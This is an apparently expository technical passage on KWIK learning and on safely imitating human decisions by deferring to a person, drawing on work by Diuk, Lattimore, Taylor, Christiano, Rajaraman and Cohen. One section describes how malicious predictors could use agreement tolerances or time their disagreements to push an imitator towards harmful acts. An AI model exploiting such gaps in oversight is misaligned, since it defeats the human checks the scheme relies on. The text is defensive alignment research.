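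Some predicted rates are too far out of range for the repair to be enough. If the learner predicts a rate of 1.1 with a claimed accuracy of 0.05, its error is at least 0.1, because no true rate exceeds 1. Either the run is one of the few in which the guarantee fails, or the doctor's rates aren't linear in the features. An imitator should stop and ask when it gets such a prediction, rather than treat it as a rate of 1.

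A wrong linear assumption can also cause large errors that the learner doesn't detect. Suppose a doctor always orders a test when exactly one of two symptoms is present, and never otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit is a rate of 0.5 for every patient, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. The rule for deferring depends only on the inputs, not on how well the predictions match the answers, so the learner stops asking once it has enough data, even though it has learned nothing useful. Adding the product of the two symptoms as a feature solves the problem. But ten features have 45 such products, and adding them all increases d from 11 to 56 and d² by a factor of 26.

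In some problems the probabilities are exactly linear. Walsh and colleagues describe a planning problem in which an action has several possible effects with unknown probabilities, and some effects look the same in some situations. For example, if an action may result in holding object X or object Y, and the agent already holds both, the agent can't tell which effect occurred. It can't learn the probabilities by counting, because it doesn't know which count to increase. But the probability of what the agent sees is the sum of the probabilities of the effects that could have produced it, so regression can recover them separately.

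The same method works for a person who picks at random among several known rules. Suppose a doctor prescribes the cheapest suitable drug for some patients, the one with the fewest side effects for others and the fastest for the rest. If a patient's cheapest drug is also the fastest and the doctor prescribes it, the learner can't tell which of those two rules the doctor used. But if the doctor chooses among the rules with the same probabilities for every patient, the learner can estimate those probabilities from patients for whom the rules disagree in different ways.

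Regression removes the protection of copying only observed choices. It can give a small probability to a drug that the doctor has never prescribed to such patients, because the doctor prescribes it to patients with some of the same features. The designer can allow only drugs that the doctor has used in similar enough cases, but then has to decide how similar is enough.

### Logistic models and Gaussian processes

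A logistic model avoids probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. It assumes that the rate is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)),

so each feature multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by a fixed factor. Suppose the base rate is 70% and each of three symptoms doubles the odds. The rate rises to about 82% with one symptom, 90% with two and 95% with three. If each symptom added 12 percentage points instead, the rate with all three would be 106%. For several possible answers, the usual extension gives each one a score θₐ·x and makes its probability proportional to e^(θₐ·x), so the probabilities always add up to one.

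The guarantee is more complicated because choices give less information about the weights when the rate is near 0 or 1. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a rate of one half and about 0.01 at 1%. A direct extension of the linear argument divides by the smallest possible slope, κ, which multiplies the error limit by 1/(4κ). The limit on the number of deferrals then grows by a factor of roughly 1/(16κ²), which is about 8 if all rates lie between 10% and 90%, and about 640 if they lie between 1% and 99%. This calculation is too pessimistic because it combines the flattest part of the curve, where the weights are hard to learn, with the steepest part, where errors in the weights matter most. Still, a designer can't use the linear count for a logistic model. Fitting the model also takes more computation, because its weights have no closed formula.

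A logistic model can be wrong too. No weights can represent the doctor who orders a test when exactly one of two symptoms is present, and the best fit is again a probability of 0.5 for every patient. The designer has to choose the features in either model, but the logistic model is usually more plausible when some rates are close to 0 or 1.

A Gaussian process replaces the list of features with a measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and gives an estimate and a standard deviation for each new input. For a fixed kernel, the estimate is the same as in ridge regression on the features that the kernel defines, even if there are infinitely many of them. The standard deviation of the estimate is proportional to w, so a learner can defer when this standard deviation is large. It must not use the standard deviation of the next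 answer instead, because that includes the person's own variation and doesn't shrink to zero with more data.

When the number of features d is infinite, the bound can't depend on it, so Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace d ln(1 + N/d) with the sum of ln(1 + λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs on which the learner deferred. The sum stays small if most inputs resemble earlier ones, but with many features, almost every input may be of a new kind, and the sum then keeps growing. For example, if two patients count as similar only when each of their features differs by less than a tenth of its range, there can be about 1,000 patients with no two alike when there are three features, and about a million when there are six.

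The choice of kernel is therefore an assumption about the person. A broad kernel makes the learner commit to predictions early and may smooth over a sharp change, such as a doctor treating patients differently from the day they turn 65. A narrow kernel can represent the change but needs far more answers. As with linear regression, the standard deviation for a fixed kernel depends only on the inputs, so bad predictions don't increase it. Designers often tune the kernel to fit the data, which may improve the predictions, but the simple guarantee then no longer applies. An ordinary Gaussian process can also predict rates below 0 or above 1, and versions that prevent this usually rely on approximations.

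### When the average is an action nobody takes

A car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road, and the driver steers 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half. The mean steering angle is zero, so an imitator that predicts the mean drives straight into the obstacle. This prediction meets the KWIK accuracy requirement because it is within ε of the true mean, and more data would only bring it closer to zero.

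Linear regression treats each output as a mean plus noise, and its guarantee covers only the mean. In the driver's case, the noise is always 10 degrees in one direction or the other. It is bounded and averages zero, so it satisfies the theorems' assumptions. However, this "noise" is the choice an imitator has to reproduce. The problem doesn't arise with a single yes-or-no answer, because its mean determines the whole distribution. But many distributions of steering angles have a mean of zero.

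Predicting the mean can be enough if any value between two of the person's actions is acceptable. If a person sets a heater to 20 degrees on some days and 21 on others, a setting of 20.5 will rarely cause trouble. The designer needs to know whether intermediate values are acceptable for the task, since the regression can't show this.

One remedy is to divide the range of actions into intervals and learn the probability of each. With 20 intervals of two degrees each, learning the probabilities for a single situation at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 takes 3,694 answers from the driver. The imitator then learns that the driver steers left half the time and right half the time, and almost never chooses an angle in between.

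When an action has several parts, the numbers of intervals multiply, so 20 for steering and 20 for braking give 400 combinations. Counting sets then gives about 56,400 answers for each situation, and the McDiarmid count is about 53,000. Wider intervals reduce the count, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the imitator chooses within an interval, so it is useless for safety if an interval contains both a safe steering angle and a dangerous one.

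When regression is combined with intervals, the probability of an interval may not be a linear function of the features. Suppose the driver's right-hand angle changes from 10 to 12 to 14 degrees as the obstacle moves further to one side. The probability of an angle between 11 and 13 degrees then goes from 0 to one half and back to 0, which no linear function of the obstacle's position can match. The designer can add features for different positions, or measure the angle relative to the edge of the obstacle, so that the driver's choices fall into the same intervals wherever the obstacle is.

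The other remedy is to assume a family of distributions and learn its parameters. Strehl and Littman do this when they use their algorithm to predict how a system moves. They assume that the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known standard deviation, so they only have to learn the mean. The standard deviation of a person's choices is usually unknown, so an imitator has to learn it too.

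How accurately each parameter must be estimated depends on how much the person's actions vary in a given situation. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by a small amount e, the total variation distance between them is about 0.4e/σ. If the means are equal and the standard deviations differ by 10%, the distance is about 0.05. In a single situation with normally distributed actions, about 1,700 answers are enough to estimate both parameters to a total distance of 0.05 at δ = 0.01. This is less than half the number needed with 20 intervals, and it doesn't depend on the range of the actions.

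Across situations, the learner can run a second regression to predict the spread. It is much better for this regression to predict the squared deviation from the estimated mean than to predict the squared action and subtract the square of the predicted mean. Suppose doses average 500 mg with a standard deviation of 50 mg, so the variance is 2,500. With the first method, an error of 5 mg in the mean adds only 25 to the variance. The second method subtracts 250,000 from 252,500, and an error of 1% in the larger number is enough to wipe out the difference. The KWIK guarantee for the second regression requires the variance to be linear in the features too, and has to allow for errors in the first regression.

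A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent the driver's choices. The best-fitting one has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and its most likely angle points at the obstacle. If every angle within 5 degrees of straight ahead leads to a collision, an imitator that samples from this distribution crashes 38% of the time, while the driver never crashes.

A mixture of two normal distributions can represent both sides, but its likelihood can have several peaks, so a fitting method may settle on a poor solution. The simple regression bounds also don't cover mixtures. Splitting the decision is easier when the alternatives are known. The learner first estimates the probability of going left, as for any yes-or-no choice, and then fits a separate distribution of angles for each side. The total variation error of the combined prediction is at most the sum of the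 errors of the two stages. But the designer has to recognize the alternatives beforehand, and the driver may have a third option, such as stopping.

A model with the right number of peaks can still have dangerous tails. A doctor whose doses average 500 mg with a standard deviation of 50 mg may never go above 600 mg, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds that limit 2.3% of the time. Those overdoses may add only about 0.02 to the total variation distance, so they are easy to miss at ε = 0.05. Over 100 patients, though, the chance of at least one overdose is about 90%. Cutting the distribution off at the largest dose the doctor has given to similar patients prevents this, but it also rules out larger doses that the doctor would occasionally prescribe.

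## Choosing among several models of the human

A designer may have several complete models of the doctor without knowing which one is right. In one model the rate of ordering a blood test might depend on the patient's age, and in another on fever. The learner then only has to find out which model to follow, rather than estimate every rate from scratch. It can identify the right model even if no situation comes up twice.

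In *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009) use weather forecasts to illustrate the problem. Someone moves to a town with k radio and TV stations. Every morning, each station's meteorologist gives a probability of rain, and every evening the newcomer writes down whether it rained. The k-meteorologists problem is to learn the true probabilities from the forecasts and these records, given that one of the meteorologists always states them correctly. Counting how often it rained on identical mornings doesn't help, because every morning may be different.

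Methods for combining expert forecasts already existed, but they never defer and only aim to do almost as well as the best forecaster overall.

### The noisy union algorithm

Diuk and colleagues build on an algorithm from Li and colleagues' original paper called noisy union. In the simplest version, each candidate is a fixed rule that gives a probability of "order" for every input. The learner does the following at each step:

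1. It collects the predictions of all the remaining candidates.
2. If they all lie within ε of one another, it predicts the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
3. Otherwise it defers, and scores each candidate by the squared difference between its prediction and the answer, recorded as 1 or 0.
4. For each pair of candidates whose predictions differ by at least ε/2, it adds the two scores to that pair's record. When a record contains m answers, it drops the candidate with the larger total.

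Suppose the doctor orders the test for 70% of patients, and two candidates predict probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. When the doctor orders the test, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, so the right candidate does better. When the doctor doesn't, the errors are 0.49 and 0.25, and the right candidate does worse. This happens for 30% of patients, so the learner can't drop a candidate for having the larger error once. A single answer refutes a candidate only if the candidate assigned it a probability of zero.

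Over many answers, the right candidate's average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and the other's is 0.25. In general, if the true rate is p, a prediction of q has an average squared error of p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is the same for every candidate, so the right one has the lowest average. The number m must be large enough for this difference to outweigh chance.

The threshold of ε/2 in step 4 limits the number of deferrals. When the learner defers, two predictions are more than ε apart, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the true candidate's prediction. Every deferral therefore adds an answer to the comparison between the true candidate and some wrong one. After m such answers the learner drops the wrong candidate, so k − 1 wrong candidates cause at most (k − 1)m deferrals. By Hoeffding's inequality, m = (8/ε²) ln((k − 1)/δ) is enough, which gives a total of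 order

(k/ε²) ln(k/δ).

For ten candidates at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this calculation gives a limit of about 196,000 deferrals. The midpoint is then within ε/2 of the true rate, which is more accurate than necessary. With fixed candidates, the designer can double both thresholds, which reduces the limit to about 49,000. This limit doesn't depend on the number of situations, and it holds for adaptive inputs. Learning 40 unrelated situations separately took up to 71,920 answers, and learning 1,024 took 2.5 million.

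Diuk and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this order in the worst case. Their proof uses a series of questions that forces the learner to eliminate the wrong candidates one at a time. Each elimination is as hard as finding the better of two slot machines, which takes on the order of (1/ε²) ln(1/δ) plays. With models of a doctor, this would happen if each wrong model were wrong about only one kind of patient, a different kind for each model. If all nine wrong models were wrong about every patient by at least ε, each answer would help eliminate all of them, and 5,442 answers would be enough.

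### Why the bound asks for 819 answers when a few dozen are enough

In the earlier example, the two candidates predict 0.7 and 0.5. If the same question keeps coming up, the learner needs (8/0.2²) ln(3/0.05), or 819, answers at δ = 0.05, using the constants from Li and colleagues' 2011 analysis of two candidates. A likelihood-ratio test needs about 35 answers on average.

The test tracks the odds between the two candidates. Each "order" multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each "don't order" multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The learner stops when the odds reach 20 to 1 either way. By the same argument as for the imaginary bets, the wrong candidate has at most a 1/20 chance of ever getting that far ahead. If the doctor's rate is 0.7, the logarithm of the odds grows by about 0.082 per answer on average and must reach ln 20, about 3.

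The difference between 819 and 35 has four causes, and the table removes them one at a time:

| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Inequality with the 2011 constants | 819 |
| Hoeffding's inequality with the exact range of the scores | 205 |
| The same, with all of δ for this comparison | 150 |
| Exact probabilities in place of Hoeffding's inequality | about 70 |
| Stopping when the odds reach 20 to 1 | about 35 on average |

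The difference between the two squared errors can take only two values, which are 0.4 apart, and using this range divides the count by four. Fixed candidates also don't need the factor of 3 in the logarithm, which reserves part of δ for each candidate's own learning. Hoeffding's inequality then overestimates the probability of a misleading result, as it did for a single coin. Finally, stopping early when the evidence is clear reduces the count, but only on average, and about 3% of runs take more than 100 answers. A designer who needs a firm KWIK bound has to add an upper limit on the number of answers.

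The squared error does have the advantage of tolerating small errors in the candidates' predictions, which matters if those predictions are themselves estimates. If a candidate gives zero probability to something that the doctor does once in 1,000 cases, its prediction is off by only 0.001. This hardly changes its squared error, but the likelihood-ratio test eliminates the candidate the first time the doctor does it.

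*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) extends the use of likelihoods to any finite number of candidates. Its learner predicts with a mixture, an average of the candidates' predictions that gives more weight to candidates under which the past answers were more likely. The weights can start equal or reflect a prior. With equal starting weights, a candidate remains plausible until the past answers are more than 1/δ times as likely under the mixture as under that candidate. The learner defers if any plausible candidate's prediction is too far from the mixture's. In the example, it drops the wrong candidate when the odds against that candidate pass 39 to 1, after about 45 answers.

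The worst-case bound has the same order as the k-meteorologists algorithm's, but Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their method is more efficient in practice, because it can drop a model without waiting for m disagreements. It also needs less computation, since it compares each candidate with the mixture instead of with every other candidate. In their protocol, the learner sees the outcome after every prediction, but the likelihood argument still holds for an imitator that updates the weights only after deferring.

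### Candidates that still have to learn

Often a designer knows only what kinds of rule the doctor might follow, such as "the rate depends on age" or "the rate depends on fever", and not the rates themselves. Diuk and colleagues call this the adaptive k-meteorologists problem. Each candidate is now a hypothesis class with its own KWIK learner. If any remaining learner defers, the algorithm defers and passes the answer to every learner that deferred. If none defers, the algorithm compares their predictions as before.

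The bound becomes order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) plus the sum of the candidates' own KWIK bounds. This sum can be the larger part, because each learner must run with accuracy ε/8 and failure probability δ/(k + 1). With ten candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a coin learner needs 98,512 answers per situation at these tighter settings, compared with 1,060 on its own. The learners can share answers when they defer on the same input, so the total may be well below the sum.

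The limit on a learner's deferrals has to hold even when the true rule is outside its hypothesis class, because the algorithm can't rule out a learner that keeps deferring. If the doctor's decisions depend on fever, a learner that groups patients by age can't find an accurate rule. But as long as it asks a fixed number of times per age group and then predicts, the algorithm can compare its predictions with those of the other learners and drop it.

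Diuk and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated network of eight computers in a ring. Whether a computer is running at the next step depends on its own state and that of its two neighbours. The learner was told that at most three computers mattered but not which, so it had 56 possible sets to choose from for each computer. It found the structure much faster than an earlier method whose bound grows with k² instead of k. In a simulated stock-trading task, it did about as well as a learner given the structure from the start, even though each candidate treated an estimate as known after only seven samples. The researchers chose seven by searching for the smallest number that still led to the best policy. The test therefore shows how cautious the bounds can be, but a designer couldn't use it to work out in advance which number is safe.

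### A mixture of good and bad predictors

Jessica Taylor's post *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* applies the same idea to imitating a human when some of the models may be malicious. It assumes that one of n predictors of the human's answers is good, but nobody knows which, and the rest may be "arbitrarily evil". Questions arrive one at a time. If the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly about a question, the system asks the human, outputs the human's answer, and uses it to score each predictor. Otherwise it outputs the consensus.

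Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions for the human would not grow much faster than n. If the good predictor gives the human's exact probabilities, the results of Diuk and colleagues and of Lattimore and colleagues already guarantee this. The bound from Lattimore and colleagues also works for free text, because it doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. With ten predictors at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 276,000 deferrals, whether the person chooses between two answers or writes a paragraph. Estimating the distribution of 20-word replies by counting was infeasible. But the guarantee requires one of the ten predictors to give the person's exact distribution over replies, which is a very strong assumption.

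The good predictor remains among the candidates, except with probability δ, so a consensus can't be far from its prediction. This limits the malicious predictors, but they can still exploit the tolerance ε. Suppose the good predictor gives a harmful act a probability of zero and a malicious one gives it 0.04. At ε = 0.05 they count as agreeing, and the midpoint is 0.02, so an imitator that samples from the midpoint commits the act about once in 50 choices. Using the lowest probability that any remaining predictor gives the act would prevent this.

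A malicious predictor can also wait for a particular question to come up and disagree then. The questions still come from the task, so the more serious problem is that the system may have to stop and ask at a bad moment. The post's partial solution is to predict which questions will come up and ask about the controversial ones beforehand. The search for these questions has to be weak. It shouldn't examine the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possibilities, because a powerful search would let a malicious predictor steer the system towards a question designed to do harm.

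### When nobody can list the candidates

Taylor's scheme responded to an open question from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano imagines a system that answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a human would say. The human has time to answer only one of them. A day goes well if all 100,000 predictions are acceptably good, and the aim is to minimize the number of bad days, even in the worst case.

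He measures predictions by their log loss. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the actual answer a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it a quarter. Over any sequence of questions, the system's predictor loses at most 10 bits more in total than some good predictor. A day is sure to go well if the expected excess loss over the good predictor that day is less than one bit.

Checking one random question each day could allow a million bad days. On a bad day, the expected excess is at least one bit, but it may all come from a single question. A random check then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding that question, so it uncovers only 1/100,000 of a bit on average. Using up all 10 bits at this rate takes 10 × 100,000 days, or more than 2,700 years.

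Christiano conjectured that no strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. An excess of 10 bits corresponds to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely models, one of which is good. If each model makes one unusual prediction, on a different question from the others, a check can test only one model at a time. The k-meteorologists problem is hard because of the same kind of case. The noise matters less here, because small errors don't make a day bad. Predicting 0.5 when the true rate is 0.7 loses only about 0.12 bits per question.

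If the system has an explicit list of models, it can come close to this limit by checking the question on which they disagree most. But a neural network, for example, may give only one distribution for each question. If it predicts "yes" with probability one half, the person may answer "yes" half the time, or the network may in effect be averaging two models, one that gives "yes" probability one and another that gives it probability zero. A check helps to choose between models only in the second case, and the network's output is the same in both. A poor score on a checked question is also ambiguous, because a good predictor might have scored just as badly.

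Christiano was more interested in a harder version, where the human answers a question by asking the system smaller ones. To estimate how many 100-bit primes there are, the human might ask how many start with 10 and how many start with 11, with each of those questions split again in the same way. There are more than 10³⁰ such questions, and one bad prediction on a much smaller question can spoil the answer to the original one.

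Nobody appears to have published a solution for predictors without an accessible list of models. Cohen and colleagues' imitator limits how often it queries the human, but it needs such a list. A common substitute is to train several networks from different random starting points and query the human when their predictions differ. But nothing guarantees that any of the networks is right, and networks trained on the same data may make the same error.

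### When no candidate is right

If none of the candidates is exactly right, the noisy union algorithm can keep one that is far worse than the best. Suppose candidate A is off by 0.1 for every patient, while candidate B is exactly right for patients under 60 and off by 0.6 for older ones. If enough younger patients arrive first, B wins the comparison and the learner drops A. It then uses B for every patient, is off by 0.6 for the older ones, and never defers again.

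Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, change the definition of KWIK learning to allow for approximation errors. They show that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to efficient reinforcement learning, but they find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

The accuracy a learner can guarantee depends on how good the best candidate is. Suppose the designer knows that one candidate is within D of the human's true rate on every question, and that the human's answers reveal the rates exactly. The learner can then drop any candidate that is ever off by more than D. If the remaining predictions spread over no more than 2(D + ε), the learner predicts the midpoint, which is within D + ε of the best candidate and so within 2D + ε of the truth. If they spread further,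 it defers to the human, whose answer eliminates at least one candidate. With k candidates, the learner therefore defers at most k − 1 times.

No learner can guarantee an error below 2D with a limited number of deferrals. Suppose D is 0.1, the candidates always predict 0.5 and 0.7, and every question is new. Each time the learner defers, the true rate is 0.6, which is within D of both predictions and so rules out neither candidate. The next rate could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. A prediction of 0.6 may be off by 0.2, and any other prediction may be off by more, so a learner that must guarantee a smaller error has to defer on every question.

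With noisy answers, a candidate within D of the truth is sure to have a lower average squared error than a rival only on questions where their predictions differ by more than 2D. If the learner counts only disagreements of at least 2D + ε, and commits to a prediction when the spread is at most twice that, the same reasoning gives an error of up to 3D + ε. With D = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.35, so a learner could predict 0.35 for the doctor who orders the test 70% of the time and still be within it. Agnostic learning is therefore useful only if the best candidate is already very accurate, and the designer has to know how accurate it is.

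*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the assumption of a correct candidate in a different way. It penalizes each wrong prediction and each abstention, and limits the learner's regret, which is the amount by which its total penalty exceeds that of the best candidate in hindsight. KWIK learning corresponds to an infinite penalty for wrong predictions, if the learner sees the right answer in every round. A limit on regret doesn't require any candidate to be right, but it covers only the total, so the learner may still make a large error in a rare situation.

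### Allowing a few mistakes

Another way to relax the KWIK promise is to keep the assumption that one candidate is right but allow a limited number of wrong predictions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that this can avoid many deferrals. The paper considers yes-or-no answers without noise, where a learner that is not allowed any mistakes can need |H| − 1 deferrals.

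Suppose the learner may make one mistake. It counts how many of the remaining candidates predict "yes" and how many predict "no". If the smaller group has fewer than √|H| members, it predicts with the majority, and otherwise it defers. Each deferral eliminates at least √|H| candidates, so there are at most √|H| such deferrals. If a majority prediction is wrong, fewer than √|H| candidates remain, and the learner can avoid another mistake by deferring whenever they disagree, which eliminates at least one candidate each time. The learner therefore defers at most 2√|H| times in total, and adjusting the threshold as it learns reduces this to about √(2|H|).

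Sayedi and colleagues relate this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, the only safe method is to go up floor by floor. With two, the first can skip floors until it breaks, and the second then tests the floors skipped since the last safe drop. A learner that may make j mistakes needs to defer at most (j + 1)|H|^(1/(j+1)) times. For 1,024 candidates, the limit falls from 1,023 with no mistakes to about 45 with one and 30 with two. With ten mistakes allowed, the learner never has to defer, because it can always follow the majority, and each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates.

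Fast algorithms also exist for particular classes. Suppose a doctor orders a test whenever a patient has at least one of certain symptoms, and the learner has to find out which of 40 symptoms count. When none of a patient's symptoms is known to count, the learner defers if exactly one is undecided, and the answer settles that symptom. If two or more are undecided, it predicts "order". If that prediction is wrong, none of them counts, so the mistake settles at least two symptoms. Each deferral settles one symptom, so a learner that makes M mistakes defers at most 40 − 2M times.

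These savings depend on the learner seeing the right answer after every prediction. In Christiano's worst case, a learner that always followed the majority of the 1,024 models would make only one mistake if it saw all the human's answers, because the first mistake would reveal the good model. With one check a day, the same mistake can recur for about 1,000 days before a check finds it. An imitator that acts alone would need a person to review its decisions.

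Noise makes even this review less informative. If the imitator predicts 0.5 for a doctor with a rate of 0.7, showing that the prediction is wrong takes about 35 answers on average, and every prediction the imitator makes in the meantime is also a mistake. Sayedi and colleagues' limits therefore don't carry over to a person whose choices vary.

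## Turning predictions into actions: sample, replay or ask

Once the learner knows the doctor's rate to within ε, the simplest way to act is to commit to the estimate and sample from it. With 40 unrelated situations at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the doctor has to answer 1,798 times in each situation before the imitator does anything useful there.

The input must also include any earlier decision the doctor would take into account, such as one made an hour ago for the same patient.

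### Replaying a recorded choice

If the estimate is a raw frequency, sampling from it means repeating a randomly chosen one of the doctor's recorded answers. For a single patient, one recorded answer is enough. It is "order" with probability 0.7, so an imitator that repeats it orders the test with probability exactly 0.7, averaged over what the doctor might have answered. For a run of 100 patients who are all in different situations, one recorded answer per situation is enough to give the imitator's runs exactly the doctor's distribution, averaged over recordings.

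Replay matches the doctor's average behaviour without requiring any of the probabilities, and it needs 40 answers for the 40 situations instead of up to 71,920. A KWIK learner couldn't rely on one stored answer per situation, because a single answer is a poor estimate of the rate.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove a version of this for experts who randomize. An expert makes H choices in each run, each choice earns between 0 and 1, and the learner gets N recorded runs. There are |S| possible situations, and the learner treats the same situation at two different steps as two separate cases. For each case it samples from the recorded frequencies, and where it has no record it picks an action uniformly at random. Its expected total payoff falls short of the expert's by at most the order of

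|S|H² ln(N)/N,

and never by more than H. The number of possible actions doesn't appear. If the learner instead had to match the expert's probabilities in total variation, its error would shrink only like √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions, even with a single situation.

The proof treats the expert's random choices as if they were drawn in advance and stored in a table, with a long list of independent draws for each case. During recording, the expert uses each list in order, one entry per visit to that case. The proof then compares two imitators. The first repeats the first entry wherever the recordings reveal it and guesses elsewhere. The second is hypothetical and can read the first entry of every list. A run visits each case at most once, so the second imitator's runs have exactly the expert's distribution, averaged over tables. The two imitators behave differently only after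 reaching a case with no record, which happens with probability at most |S|H ln(N)/N and lowers the payoff by at most H. Sampling from the recorded frequencies gives the same average payoff as repeating the first entry.

Suppose a run has ten patients, each equally likely to be in any of 40 situations whatever the doctor does. After 300 recorded runs, a new run has about a 0.5% chance of reaching a case without a record, so the average distribution of the imitator's runs is within 0.005 of the doctor's. But each of the 400 cases (10 patients × 40 situations) has only about 7.5 recorded answers, so an estimate of a 70% rate is typically off by 17 percentage points. The general bound allows for rare situations, so it requires about 43,000 runs to bring the chance of an unrecorded case down to 10%.

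Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better than order |S|H²/N in the worst case, even if the expert never randomizes and tells the learner the exact probabilities in every situation it visits during learning. In their hardest example, every wrong action leads to a state with no further payoff, and some situations are too rare to appear in the data. These unrecorded situations cause the difficulty, and the expert's randomness adds at most a logarithmic factor. This learner has to act alone once the N runs are over, but an imitator that can still defer doesn't have to guess. It asks the first time each case comes up and repeats the answer in later runs, which makes it the same as the imaginary imitator. Each run then matches the doctor exactly on average, and the imitator asks at most 400 questions.

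This result is consistent with Foster and colleagues' example, in which an expert's random first choice decides the payoff of the whole run and the learner loses about H/√n after n recorded runs. Foster and colleagues want a small loss for the recordings the learner actually has. For a given set of recordings, the learner's frequency for the first choice is off by about 1/√n, which can make its payoff too low or too high. Rajaraman and colleagues average over all possible recordings, so these errors cancel.

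The average is meaningful if many imitators learn from separate recordings. If 1,000 clinics each record one answer from their own doctors, about 700 clinics will always order the test. If they all copy the same recording, either all will order it or none will.

### What replay loses when a situation comes up again

Suppose two patients in the same situation arrive during one run. The doctor tests both 49% of the time, only one 42% of the time and neither 9% of the time. An imitator that replays a single recorded answer tests both 70% of the time and neither 30% of the time, but never only one. With 100 such patients, it tests all or none of them, and the distance between its runs and the doctor's is almost 1. The case of the inspector who audits 5% of tax returns is worse, because an imitator that replays one of the inspector's decisions has a 95% chance of never auditing anyone.

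One solution is to use each recorded answer only once. If the answers are independent, the imitator then reproduces the doctor's distribution exactly, however often a situation recurs. But it needs one human answer for every action, so it doesn't reduce the number of human decisions. The doctor can make them earlier or at a more convenient time, or the clinic may already have them on record.

A compromise is to keep T answers and pick one at random each time. The table shows the approximate total variation distance between the imitator's runs and the doctor's, for 100 patients in one situation and a doctor who orders 70% of the time. The middle column gives the distance after averaging the imitator's behaviour over all possible recordings. The last column gives the distance for a single set of recordings, averaged over all possible sets.

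| Recorded answers T | Behaviour averaged over recordings | One set of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 with probability 0.99 for the particular recordings the designer has took 26,492 answers. A few hundred answers are enough if only the average over recordings matters.

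Replay also fails when the inputs depend on the recordings. Suppose a doctor prescribes a strong painkiller to half of the patients with each of ten complaints. An imitator that replays one recorded answer per complaint always prescribes it for some complaints and never for the others. Patients who want the drug can find out which complaints get it and report one of those. At least one of the ten does with probability 99.9%, so these patients can almost certainly get the drug. If the imitator instead samples from probabilities accurate to within 0.05, nobody can raise their chance above 55% by changing what they report. KWIK guarantees still hold when people choose inputs based on the imitator's earlier answers, which a guarantee that holds only on average over recordings doesn't cover.

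### Asking with the leftover probability

Sampling and replay both switch sharply from asking to acting. Cohen and colleagues' imitator can sometimes ask and sometimes act in the same situation. It keeps a list of models of the human and takes each action with the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns it. These minimums add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and the imitator asks the human with the remaining probability.

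Suppose there are two plausible models. One assigns probability 0.9 to action a and 0.1 to action b, and the other assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes a with probability 0.6, takes b with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. A KWIK learner with ε = 0.1 would ask every time, because no prediction is within 0.1 of both 0.9 and 0.6.

The leftover rule needs about as many answers as the KWIK learner to tell the models apart. If the first model is right, it takes about 20 answers to make it 99 times as likely as the other. The KWIK learner gets them from the first 20 cases and then acts alone, while the leftover rule takes nearly 70 cases to collect them. The leftover rule is more useful when a situation comes up only a few times, because the imitator can act as early as the first case.

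However, the resulting behaviour is slightly distorted. When asked, the human chooses with their own probabilities, so if the first model is right, b occurs with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13 instead of 0.1. If the second is right, b occurs with probability 0.22 instead of 0.4. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. Including the human's answers, the probability of any action is then at most 1 + θ times the human's, where θ is the probability of asking.

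This limit is relative, so it also protects against rare acts. Suppose a doctor orders a lethal dose once in a million choices, whatever the situation. Even if the imitator asks 30% of the time, the chance of a lethal dose in 100 choices is at most 0.013%, compared with 0.01% for the doctor. An additive accuracy of 0.01 allowed a 63% chance. As long as one of the plausible models has the rate right, the minimum over those models is no higher than the true rate, so the imitator doesn't need the millions of answers it would take to estimate that rate.

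### Which models count as plausible

The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models and gives each a positive prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each time the human answers, the imitator multiplies a model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that answer, and rescales the weights. Its own actions don't change the weights. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps those that satisfy

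weight of the model ≥ α × (total weight of that model and all models ranked above it).

With weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the second model stays in the set because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but the third drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The model with the largest weight always stays, and the set never contains more than 1/α models. A dropped model can return if later answers raise its weight.

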